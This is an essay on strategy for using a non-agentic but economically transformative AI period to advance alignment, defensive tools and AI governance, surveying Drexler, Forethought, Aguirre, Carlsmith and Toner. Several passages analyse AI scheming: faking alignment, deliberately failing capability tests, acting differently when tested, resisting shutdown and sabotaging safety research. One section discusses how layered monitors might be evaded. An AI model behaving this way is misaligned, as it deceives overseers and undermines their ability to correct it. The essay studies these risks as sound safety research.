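# Using an economically transformative but non-agentic AI period to strengthen alignment and governance

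## The question and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence may transform the economy well before anyone builds a general agent, meaning an AI system that can act competently on its own in almost any setting. Some people who work on AI strategy hope that events will go in that order, with a long enough gap to use the earlier AI to prepare for general agents. This preparation period starts when AI becomes useful enough to help with the preparation and ends when general agents arrive.

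Getting ready involves work on alignment, defensive technology, state capacity and institutions. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions count when they differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) allows misalignment to mean a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system could do what its developer intends and still be misaligned from the public's point of view.

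Defensive technology makes attacks harder to carry out, or less harmful when they succeed. Examples include software that finds and repairs security holes before criminals find them, and screening of commercial DNA orders, which makes it harder to obtain the ingredients of a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field the offence-defence balance, and defensive work tries to shift it toward defenders.

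State capacity is a government's ability to decide on policies and carry them out competently. Institutions are the standing rules and bodies through which people coordinate and settle disputes, such as courts, liability law, inspection regimes and treaties. Strong institutions and state capacity often go together, but a country can pass a good AI law and have no engineers at the regulator to enforce it, and a capable civil service can lack the legal power to act.

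### Learned skill and working things out

The hope for a preparation period draws on a distinction made by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 divided general intelligence into crystallized and fluid parts. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Crystallized intelligence* (2019) defines the crystallized part as the ability to solve problems with knowledge and methods a person already has from learning and experience. The entry also mentions the argument that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, measures crystallized intelligence.

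In AI, crystallized skill is competence learned from training data and applied to tasks that resemble that data. A language model relies on it to draft a residential lease, since its training data held thousands of leases that differ from the new one in the names, the rent and perhaps a clause about pets. Fluid intelligence is the ability to work out unfamiliar problems with little relevant prior experience. A system given the rules of a newly invented board game would have to rely mostly on fluid intelligence to play well.

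These are two ends of a scale, and a solver can often reach the same answer from either end. The psychologist John Horn illustrated this with a puzzle about a hospital with 100 patients. Some have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the rest are barefoot, and the other half wear two shoes. How many shoes are there? A pupil who knows algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients, adds their x shoes to the 2 × (100 − x)/2 shoes of the two-legged patients, and gets 100. A child who has never seen algebra can notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, just like the one-legged ones, and also get 100. The answer alone doesn't show which method the solver used, and the same is true of an AI's answers.

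One way around this problem is to vary how familiar the task is. *Trapped in the Past?* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) does this with chess. It sorts positions by how close they are to the training corpus and evaluates the play with chess engines, which are far stronger than any human player. A model that plays as well in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones is doing more than recalling its training data. Chess suits the method because huge collections of games are public. For most office work, nobody outside the developer knows what the training data contained, so outsiders often have to guess how familiar a task was to the model.

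### Tools, agents and general agents

AI systems also differ in what they do with their abilities. Tool AI answers, predicts or carries out a bounded task on request and pursues no goals of its own over time. An agent plans and acts over many steps toward a goal with little supervision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts instructions such as "send this email" with aims such as "increase customer satisfaction". The first task ends when the email is sent, while the second involves choosing what to do, checking whether it worked and trying something else, perhaps for months. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an agent similarly in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and add that it has to adapt to uncertain outcomes and may hand tasks to other agents.

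A general agent is an agent that can learn and act competently in almost any domain, including unfamiliar ones. Handling unfamiliar domains requires fluid intelligence. A system that does a thousand jobs well because its developer trained it on each one is very broad, but it is not a general agent unless it can also learn jobs it wasn't trained on.

Agency comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. The 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, because it needs much more supervision than the car but can do many more kinds of task.

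Whether a system is agentic also depends on the software around the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model with access to tools such as a web browser, one level above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and at the same level on generality. They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles in different settings. A model that is a tool in a chat window can become an agent once a developer gives it a browser, a memory and a program that keeps prompting it to take the next step. "Non-agentic" therefore describes a whole system, and it can stop being true without any change to the model.

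### Why "non-agentic" and "lacking fluid intelligence" differ

Talk of a preparation period tends to run these properties together. Either can occur without the other.

The clearest example of a tool with strong fluid intelligence so far exists only as a design. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* breaks agency down into general intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have general intelligence, no goals and almost no affordances. It would only form theories that explain the available observations and use them to estimate how probable a given answer to a question is.

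| | Relies mostly on crystallized skill | Has strong fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | A translation system that turns a contract into French on request | A Scientist AI that estimates the probability of answers to new scientific questions (proposed) |
| **Agent** | A coding agent that spends many hours moving a company's software from one common framework to another | A general agent that takes over an unfamiliar business and learns to run it |

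The coding agent is the easiest to misclassify. It is an agent by any of the definitions above, because it plans, edits files, runs tests and corrects its own errors for hours without supervision. But working this long is only weak evidence of fluid intelligence, because programmers have moved software between common frameworks so often, and written about it so much, that almost every step resembles something in the training data.

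To be useful, a predictor like the Scientist AI has to look things up and run calculations, which already sounds like acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses this by splitting the system into the predictor and surrounding software called the scaffold. The scaffold may search and query databases under explicit, audited criteria, and the predictor only receives the results as further information. The design permits a tool call only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and it rules out any training that would teach the predictor to steer the world through its calls.

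The phrase "a non-agentic period" is ambiguous. If all AI systems were tools, some could still have strong fluid intelligence, and if AI had only learned skill, many systems could still be agents. In its ideal form, the strategy assumes that AI lacks both agency and strong fluid intelligence, but that its learned skill is enough to transform an economy.

### Which property each safety benefit depends on

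Human review at every step depends on the AI lacking agency. When a tool answers and stops, a person decides what happens next and has a chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that a system gains autonomy only as people direct and oversee it less often or less strongly. Fluid intelligence has little to do with this, because even a brilliant tool's answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

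The hope that AI will not resist its operators also depends on its lack of lasting goals. A system with such goals can have reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that if the system can also tell when it is being tested, it can behave one way in the test and another way afterwards. A system without goals has no reason to do these things, however capable it is.

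Weak fluid intelligence would offer a different protection, one that also covers agents. An agent with bad aims but only learned (crystallized) skill would probably struggle to deceive its overseers for long, because keeping up a deception in front of testers, monitoring software and suspicious colleagues means improvising in situations that no training example covers. People could also forecast where such a system would be competent and where it would fail. It would be especially prone to what Bengio and colleagues call out-of-distribution failure, a breakdown on inputs, environments or tasks that the system did not meet in training.

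The length of the period also depends on fluid intelligence. If every new skill needs its own data, abilities arrive field by field, slowly enough for outsiders to follow. In that case, AI would speed up the routine parts of AI research without taking over the search for new methods. If fluid intelligence improves quickly, these limits no longer slow progress, even if every system in use is still a tool.

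Neither property prevents misuse or what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. A person with bad intentions can supply the goal that a tool lacks, and may need no help beyond the tool's learned skill in chemistry or hacking. People could also come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control, even if the AI is only a chatbot with no goals.

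### What "economically transformative" would mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did. A general-purpose technology, in the economist's sense, is broad and also meets the further conditions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list: it keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions. Possible measures of how transformative AI is include growth, the share of tasks that AI performs, and employment.

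Growth is the most demanding measure. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, doubling about every 35 years. That average already includes the effects of electricity, cars and computers, so AI that only matched electricity might just sustain the same rate, and its effect would be hard to see in the figures. A bigger effect than electricity's should mean growth of something like 5 percent a year, which would double output per person in about 14 years, or 10 percent, which would double it in about 7.

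Tasks give a more direct measure, but exposure to AI is different from automation. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones are exposed to general-purpose AI, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS, an association of security professionals. This means AI could change those jobs, either by helping the worker or by replacing part of the work. The share of tasks automated is a stricter measure. It is the share of all paid work, weighted by cost, that AI does with little human help. Productivity rises by roughly this share multiplied by the cost savings on the automated tasks. If AI takes over tasks that make up 20 percent of an economy's costs and does them 30 percent more cheaply, productivity rises by about 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent. Over ten years, that adds about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which is large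 for one technology but not historically unprecedented.

Employment is harder to interpret, because a technology can change work without reducing the number of people who have it. Electric motors changed the layout of factories and the daily work of most people in them without causing lasting mass unemployment. Bengio and colleagues count changes in required skills and the spread of wages as labour market disruption, along with changes in the availability of jobs. Hours worked and labour's share of national income are also relevant. If both fell along with employment while output grew, that would be a strong sign that AI was replacing workers on a large scale.

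Figures from the AI industry are weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues report that revenues from frontier models grew by more than 400 percent in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the output of one of the world's thirty largest economies. These figures measure what buyers and investors spend on AI, and AI's effect on output in the rest of the economy may come much later. Public power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. A preparation period could therefore begin long before it shows up in growth statistics.

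The pure case, a period without agents, is already partly hypothetical. In December 2026 AI systems work as agents, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to explain by crystallized skill alone. Casper and colleagues date the sharp rise in the deployment of agents to 2025, report that levels of autonomy rose in parallel, and find that both trends continued into 2026. Non-agentic tools have not disappeared, and the same group lists their use as guardrails for agents among its research priorities. An argument that assumes there are no agents can therefore hold only for an idealized period, but one that assumes only that there are no general agents can still apply to the mixed period of 2025 and 2026, as long as none of the agents now in use is general.

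## The case for using the period to prepare

People who want to use a preparation period disagree about where it would come from. Some expect it to arrive by default, because current methods improve learned skills faster than the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, or because companies will mostly want AI for limited tasks. Others think the default order of events is dangerous but can be changed, and want to speed up protective uses of AI so that they arrive before the dangers. A third group wants governments to block general agents for now and let companies build tools instead. These positions are compatible, and the best case for the strategy draws on all three.

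### A period that comes by default

On the default view, language models will keep gaining mostly crystallized skill, so progress in each field will depend on the supply of suitable data. Companies can generate endless practice problems in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Medical data often has to come from slow, expensive experiments on living things. AI could therefore take over a lot of office work while still doing badly at jobs for which nobody has gathered data. In AI research, people would still have to judge which experiments are worth running and then wait for the results.

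Weak fluid intelligence would also hinder scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while secretly working toward other goals. A schemer has to improvise in front of its overseers, and it may also have to fail some tests on purpose, such as a hacking test it could pass, without leaving signs of that decision in its written reasoning.

Developers can take advantage of this by combining several defences: capability tests, tools that search the model's internal activity for signs of deception, specialized AI monitors and tight computer security. If an AI that schemes clumsily has a 50 percent chance of getting past each of four independent checks, it will get past all four only about 6 percent of the time. But a system with strong fluid intelligence might find one trick that defeats every check, and then adding more would hardly help.

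Supporters of this argument give it limited weight. One of them, writing in 2026, gave only about a 20 percent chance that this pattern would seriously slow AI compared with the median forecast of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting rapid progress. They also expected researchers to find more data-efficient designs eventually, which could make existing safety methods useless. AI's mathematical discoveries are evidence against slow growth in fluid intelligence, but weaker evidence than they seem, because mathematics is one of the fields where developers can most easily produce training data.

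The engineer Eric Drexler has a different reason to expect useful AI without general agents, one that doesn't depend on AI being bad at anything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing range of services that people produce through research and development. In this model, called *Comprehensive AI Services*, agents are one kind of product among many, and progress in AI doesn't depend on them. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but thought the general picture still fitted.

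Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how services could handle a large project. For example, a government that wants to build a vaccine factory could have several AI systems draft competing plans and others look for flaws in them. Officials would choose a plan with AI advice. Specialized systems would then carry out limited tasks, each with its own budget and powers, while monitors check the results and the officials revise the plan. Every component could be far better than any human expert at its job without any single agent running the project.

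Drexler argues that the components need not seek power, partly because a job with a fixed deadline and budget gives a system little reason to gather resources or protect itself. He adds that evolution kept only the animals that survived, whereas developers select AI models for doing tasks well. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would be dangerous, but he regards building one as a choice. Because components might also collude, he would give them opposing roles, train them differently and restrict their communication, so that the whole system could be trustworthy even if some components were not.

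If this is right, people could use very capable AI for safety research before they had fully solved alignment. The argument is weakest on whether there will be demand for AI organized this way. Drexler gives good reasons to think that companies could do it, but a company that drops the human decision-makers may be faster and cheaper than one that keeps them. Many of the agents of 2026 fit his picture, since they work on a bounded job, such as moving a company's software to a new framework, but customers may later want agents for more than bounded jobs.

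### Changing what arrives first

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, treats the order of events as something people can influence. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three paths:

- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. The world suddenly faces superintelligent agents, meaning agents far more capable than people, with much the same institutions as today.
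- **Turbocharged economy.** AI that can handle larger and larger tasks speeds up many industries and most research. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, while many workers lose their jobs and the number of billionaires grows. An intelligence explosion comes later.
- **Epistemics first.** AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background much as a search engine does. By the time strong agents arrive, people can understand their situation better, provided that the AI has informed them and not manipulated them.

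The epistemics-first path comes closest to a non-agentic period, at least in its early stages. The turbocharged economy contains agents well before the intelligence explosion, so it better matches 2025 and 2026.

Each path calls for different work now. Someone who expects a silent explosion should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. In a turbocharged economy, legal rules for agents and a healthy balance of power among people would be more urgent. If epistemics came first, ways to measure which AI advisers deserve trust would be valuable. Some plans that now look too ambitious because they need cooperation on a huge scale might then become feasible.

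Forethought gives two replies to the objection that general agents matter most, so people should prepare only for them. First, technology rarely advances in huge jumps, so systems somewhat weaker than general agents should already be able to change a great deal. Second, many more people, and much more AI, will be available to work on the later transitions, but only people working now can shape the early ones. The second reply is persuasive as long as the later help arrives in time to be useful.

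Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes speeding up the development of three clusters of tools that could reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes.

| Cluster | Examples | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic tools | Forecasting systems, fact-checkers, help with philosophical questions | Leaders see dangers earlier and make fewer disastrous mistakes |
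| Coordination tools | Automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that protects privacy | Rivals find agreements they both prefer and can check that the other side complies |
| Tools for specific risks | Automated alignment research, stronger information security, detection of dangerous viruses | Safety methods keep up with new AI, thieves find models harder to steal, and health agencies contain outbreaks |

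Such a tool might, for example, help verify a treaty. Two countries may both prefer to develop AI more slowly, but neither wants to slow down while the other secretly races ahead. An AI inspector could examine each side's computing centres and report whether they comply without revealing other secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools in general could also help a small group take power, and that tools that make promises credible can make threats credible too.

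A few months can matter a lot because safety may depend on which of two capabilities comes first. Suppose AI that can help criminals find security holes is due in month 20, and AI that can reliably repair them is due in month 22. Attackers would have the advantage for two months. Speeding up the repair tool by three months would bring it to month 19, before the threat. If the repair tool were due in month 40, the same effort would only shorten the attackers' advantage from 20 months to 17.

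Nobody knows these dates in advance, so the benefit of a speed-up is a higher chance that the protective tool arrives before the danger. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the danger to a year after it, a three-month speed-up reverses the order in one case out of eight (3 months out of 24). If the range is only six months either way, the chance is one in four. Fast progress in AI tends to push these dates closer together, so a small speed-up reverses the order more often. But the resulting lead may be only a few weeks, and it helps little if nobody has installed the tool.

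Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to gain those months:

1. **Data and evaluation.** People can collect examples of the work they want AI to do, such as researchers' working notes, and build tests that show whether it does the work well.
2. **Scaffolding and further training.** Better surrounding software, or extra training after the main run, can get more out of an existing model. The gain may disappear with the next model, but it could still cover a critical few months.
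3. **Computing power.** As AI does more of the research, the allocation of computing power will increasingly decide which fields advance. Company leaders and governments could reserve a share for protective work.
4. **Barriers outside AI.** Some tools mainly need a better interface, a trusted brand or an institution that is ready to use them.

Collecting data would be especially effective if AI relied mostly on crystallized skill, because the people who chose the data would partly choose which skills AI gained first. The default view and the sequencing strategy therefore support each other.

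The likely gains are modest. Forethought expects a head start of only weeks or months on some tools, especially those companies already want to sell, and possibly years on tools that few investors care about. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that market forces can cancel a head start and that new technology can make earlier work irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation software. Forethought therefore favours neglected tools, short-term goals and assets such as good datasets, which can outlast any one model.

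Speeding up a protective tool might also speed up AI in general. Negotiation software probably has little effect on general progress, but a system that automates safety research could also help automate other research. Forethought weighs this risk against the benefit of having the tool earlier. It still prefers speeding up protective tools to slowing down dangerous projects, mainly because a small group can build a useful tool without anyone's agreement, whereas an investor who abandons a risky project may simply be replaced by another. But dangerous projects don't need anyone's agreement either, so the sequencing strategy works best where protective tools are neglected and dangerous ones don't already have rich backers.

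### Holding the period open by choice

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to use law to close the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised March 2025), he argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, developers could still build systems that lack one of these, but powerful ones would need careful management.

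Aguirre's definition of tool AI covers more than AI that only answers on request. It includes a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant general adviser that cannot act on its own. It also includes composite systems whose parts people can monitor, an idea Aguirre credits partly to Drexler.

The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes four measures. Developers would first have to report how much computation they used to train and run any model that exceeds 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Governments would then impose hard caps, starting at 10²⁷ operations for all the computation behind a model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. A system running at that maximum speed would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ operations. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, but it is much easier for inspectors to measure than intelligence.

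The caps alone might still allow a dangerous AGI, so the plan adds strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Their makers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and each company involved could owe the full amount. Companies could avoid this rule by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Building tools would then be much less risky for a company than building general agents. Finally, the plan adds a licensing system with stricter safety requirements for more capable models. Licensing would take longer to set up than new liability rules.

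Enforcement would rely on the small number of companies that make advanced AI chips. Chips can have security features that restrict them to approved software, as many phones already do. A regulator could license a certain amount of computation at a time, and the model would stop when the licence ran out. Aguirre thinks this would require far less surveillance than people tend to assume, because the rules would directly affect only a few large firms.

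In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by waiting to build AGI. AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. Aguirre also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. Aguirre accepts that delaying cures for some diseases would be a real loss. He thinks waiting is worth it because people can build AGI later if they learn to do so safely, but may be unable to undo a disaster.

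Meanwhile governments would run a large programme to make AI secure and controllable. It would develop mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, such as a working off switch, and use AI to rewrite vulnerable software. Aguirre also wants AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users. He thinks current AI could help large groups of people settle disputes and understand one another, but that the market won't produce these tools on its own.

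Aguirre doesn't expect the gates to hold forever. As chips improve, ever smaller clusters will reach the caps, and better algorithms may make the caps irrelevant or force regulators to lower them. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In that case, the law would have to control how people use these systems as well as which ones companies train.

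The plan also needs rivals to agree, above all China and the United States. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* offers a reason they might. Suppose AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, and suppose each country values resources logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same to it. If two countries that now hold half each cooperate, each ends up with 500 times today's world total, and its utility rises by ln(1000), or about 6.9. A country that raced and won 90 percent would gain only another ln(900/500), or about 0.6. If losing the race meant staying at its present level, a chance of losing of about 8 percent would be enough to make racing the worse choice.

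This argument is strong for leaders who care mainly about wealth, but weaker for those who fear an attack by a rival with more resources. Drexler acknowledges that abundance alone doesn't solve the security problem. He would add ways to verify what each side is doing, and defences that protect a country without threatening its neighbours. AI might help to build both, which is one reason to want the coordination tools early.

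The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, tried to describe such a future concretely. In its Tool AI scenario, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers imagine a world that concentrates on controllable systems with limited agency, and ask whether these could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The contributors include Aguirre, Cotton-Barratt and the economist Anton Korinek. A companion scenario covers d/acc, a programme for speeding up defensive and decentralized technology. *Two new AI futures mapped out* sets both scenarios in the years up to 2035 and presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. They can show which conditions a Tool AI future would need, but they are not evidence that it is likely.

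In May 2026, Aguirre again argued for purpose-built tools, along with liability, limits on access and international cooperation, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for people to keep the authority and ability to override AI systems. Agents were already in wide use by then, but Aguirre's proposed limit applies only to systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once, and governments could still try to enforce it.

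### When to slow down

If governments and companies can slow AI development only for a limited time, they have to decide when to do it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this choice in an essay on "AI for AI safety", his term for using AI labour to help civilization deal with the alignment problem. Slowing down is one form of capability restraint, which means deliberately limiting the development of more capable AI.

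Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI helps researchers build more capable AI, which then helps them even more. In the safety loop, people use AI that they can safely control to improve alignment methods, estimate risks and strengthen their ability to hold back AI development. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI for further safety work. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

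An example shows why Carlsmith worries about the balance between capabilities and alignment research. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster but alignment research only twice as fast. Developers then make a normal year of capabilities progress in about five weeks. Alignment researchers do only ten weeks' worth of work in that time, and without restraint the gap keeps growing.

He would therefore concentrate on a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety work radically, if people can get it to do that work, but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The non-agentic period is a special case, in which AI has no such way because it lacks agency altogether. Agents can also fall inside the sweet spot, as long as other safeguards keep them from taking power.

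The case for waiting until this period to pause AI development is that AI would help safety researchers get more done in each month of the pause. A six-month pause yields 6.6 months' worth of work at the old rate if AI makes them 10 percent more productive, and 18 months' worth if it makes them three times as productive. Waiting still longer might yield more, but by then AI might be able to take over, and people would have to trust it not to.

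The resulting strategy has five steps: reaching the sweet spot, or creating it by adding precautions; staying there as long as possible; learning to get useful safety work out of the AI; doing a great deal of that work; and, with luck, ending up in a much better situation. Carlsmith stresses that each step may be hard. Staying in the sweet spot takes restraint, and doing enough safety work requires companies to be willing to devote computing power to safety instead of better products.

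Carlsmith also doubts that the supply of restraint is fixed. An early pause might make a later one easier, because governments would have practised cooperating and set up ways to enforce a pause. People also have good reason to distrust a developer who races ahead while promising to stop just before AI becomes dangerous. Carlsmith sees no decisive argument for saving all restraint for the sweet spot, and his caution seems right, since inspection systems and treaties take years to build.

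There may also be no sweet spot. AI capable enough to transform safety work might already be able to disempower humanity, or progress might be so fast that the safe interval is very short. Even in a long interval, people might fail to tell good safety research from bad, and power-seeking AI might sabotage the research while doing other work well. Because of these worries, some people think humans must make major progress on alignment before using AI for it. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about alignment, want humans to improve their own intelligence first.

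In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that each developer has its own level of capability and its own limit of safe development, so a careful company in its sweet spot doesn't protect anyone from a careless rival. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the problem of many developers elsewhere and had deliberately kept the model simple. The objection still matters, because a pause by one company gains little time if its competitors continue. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before people have seriously tried to use it for alignment.

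### What all three versions assume

Whether the period comes by default, through a change in the order of technologies or by law, the case for using it rests on the same premises:

1. AI becomes useful for preparation before general agents arrive, and the gap is long enough to finish something important. A legal limit can lengthen the gap, but only while countries and companies respect it.
2. AI can do the work that preparation requires. This sits uneasily with the default view, because the weaker AI's fluid intelligence is, the less it can help with alignment problems that nobody knows how to solve.
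3. People can tell whether the AI's safety work is any good, and the AI doesn't secretly undermine it.
4. Defenders put protective tools into use before attackers exploit the same advances.
5. Companies and governments spend enough of the new AI labour on preparation and are competent enough to use the results.
6. The wealth and upheaval that AI brings leave societies at least as willing and able to prepare as they were before.
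7. Methods that work on the AI of the period still work on general agents, even if those agents have a very different design.

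## The case for building resilience whatever comes next

All three versions of the strategy depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Some people would rather prepare in ways that help whether general agents arrive in two years, in thirty or never. They want to make societies more resilient, meaning better able to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, whatever its source. A city that can restart its power grid within hours is safer from criminals with AI hacking tools, misaligned agents and bad storms.

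### Why access limits only buy time

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, lock down dangerous models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and build in safeguards against misuse. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that societies aren't ready. But she doubts that anyone can keep such AI scarce for long.

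Her argument starts with two opposite trends. The best model costs more and more to train, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. A policy aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any time, therefore has to cover only a few rich companies, while one aimed at a fixed capability has to cover more people every year. The risk of terrorism depends on fixed capabilities, because a model that can help a novice make smallpox remains just as dangerous when a better model comes out.

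The cost of a given AI capability can fall quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that first cost $1 billion would cost $1 million after six years and $10,000 after ten. A government that can monitor everyone who spends $1 billion on computing cannot monitor everyone who spends $10,000.

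Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner criticizes people who conclude that, because the danger remains, governments should do nothing. She proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability being foreseen or shown at the frontier and its becoming widely available. During this time, power grid operators could rework their security, software companies could build the best models' defensive skills into their products, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She offers these examples only as a sketch, but they show that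 much of the work doesn't require AI.

Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new frontier models private for a while, and better forecasts can lengthen it by giving defenders an earlier start. Toner praises uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. If a trial in January shows that a capability is close, and anyone can download a model that has it the following January, defenders have 12 months to prepare. Delaying the public model by three months would give them 15 months. Getting the same trial result three months earlier would add as much time without restricting anyone.

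Toner doesn't promise this will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't like humanity's chances. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to adapt.

She also says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. For problems at the frontier, she finds some restrictions promising. Export controls can't stop someone from running a model on eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

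### Resilience or non-proliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion from a more conservative forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, whose economic effects spread slowly because companies had to build products and reorganize their work. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

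Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, though. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute: a criminal doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new tool. Their case on misuse therefore depends on what defenders can do. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economic forecast but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

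- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that officials expect but nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

An intervention can count as extraordinary without all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order against releasing powerful open models, issued before any had caused harm, would have all three, while paying for a hospital's security audit would have none.

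Kapoor and Narayanan argue that non-proliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Governments that tried to keep it scarce would need ever wider powers, perhaps including licences for each new model and limits on where researchers can travel. A single breakthrough in cheap training could then defeat the system, and the damage would be worst in a country that had neglected its other defences.

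Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from computer security. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Although anyone can download these tools, defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds once took down leading shopping sites. The comparison is also weaker now that agents are in use, because an agent may be able to find a flaw and also work out how to exploit it, a step that fuzzers leave to a person.

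Governments spend little on resilience despite its usefulness, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and someone has to get warnings and help to thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities. In the United States, decades of added veto points and procedures have made this hard. An order aimed at a few AI companies is much easier because the president can issue it alone, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk. This explains why restrictions are popular, but it doesn't show that they work better. The resilience strategy's greatest weakness is that it relies heavily on coordination, which governments currently do badly.

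### Why short delays may still be necessary

The dispute is mostly about indefinite restrictions. Toner supports short delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to a model that was strong at hacking.

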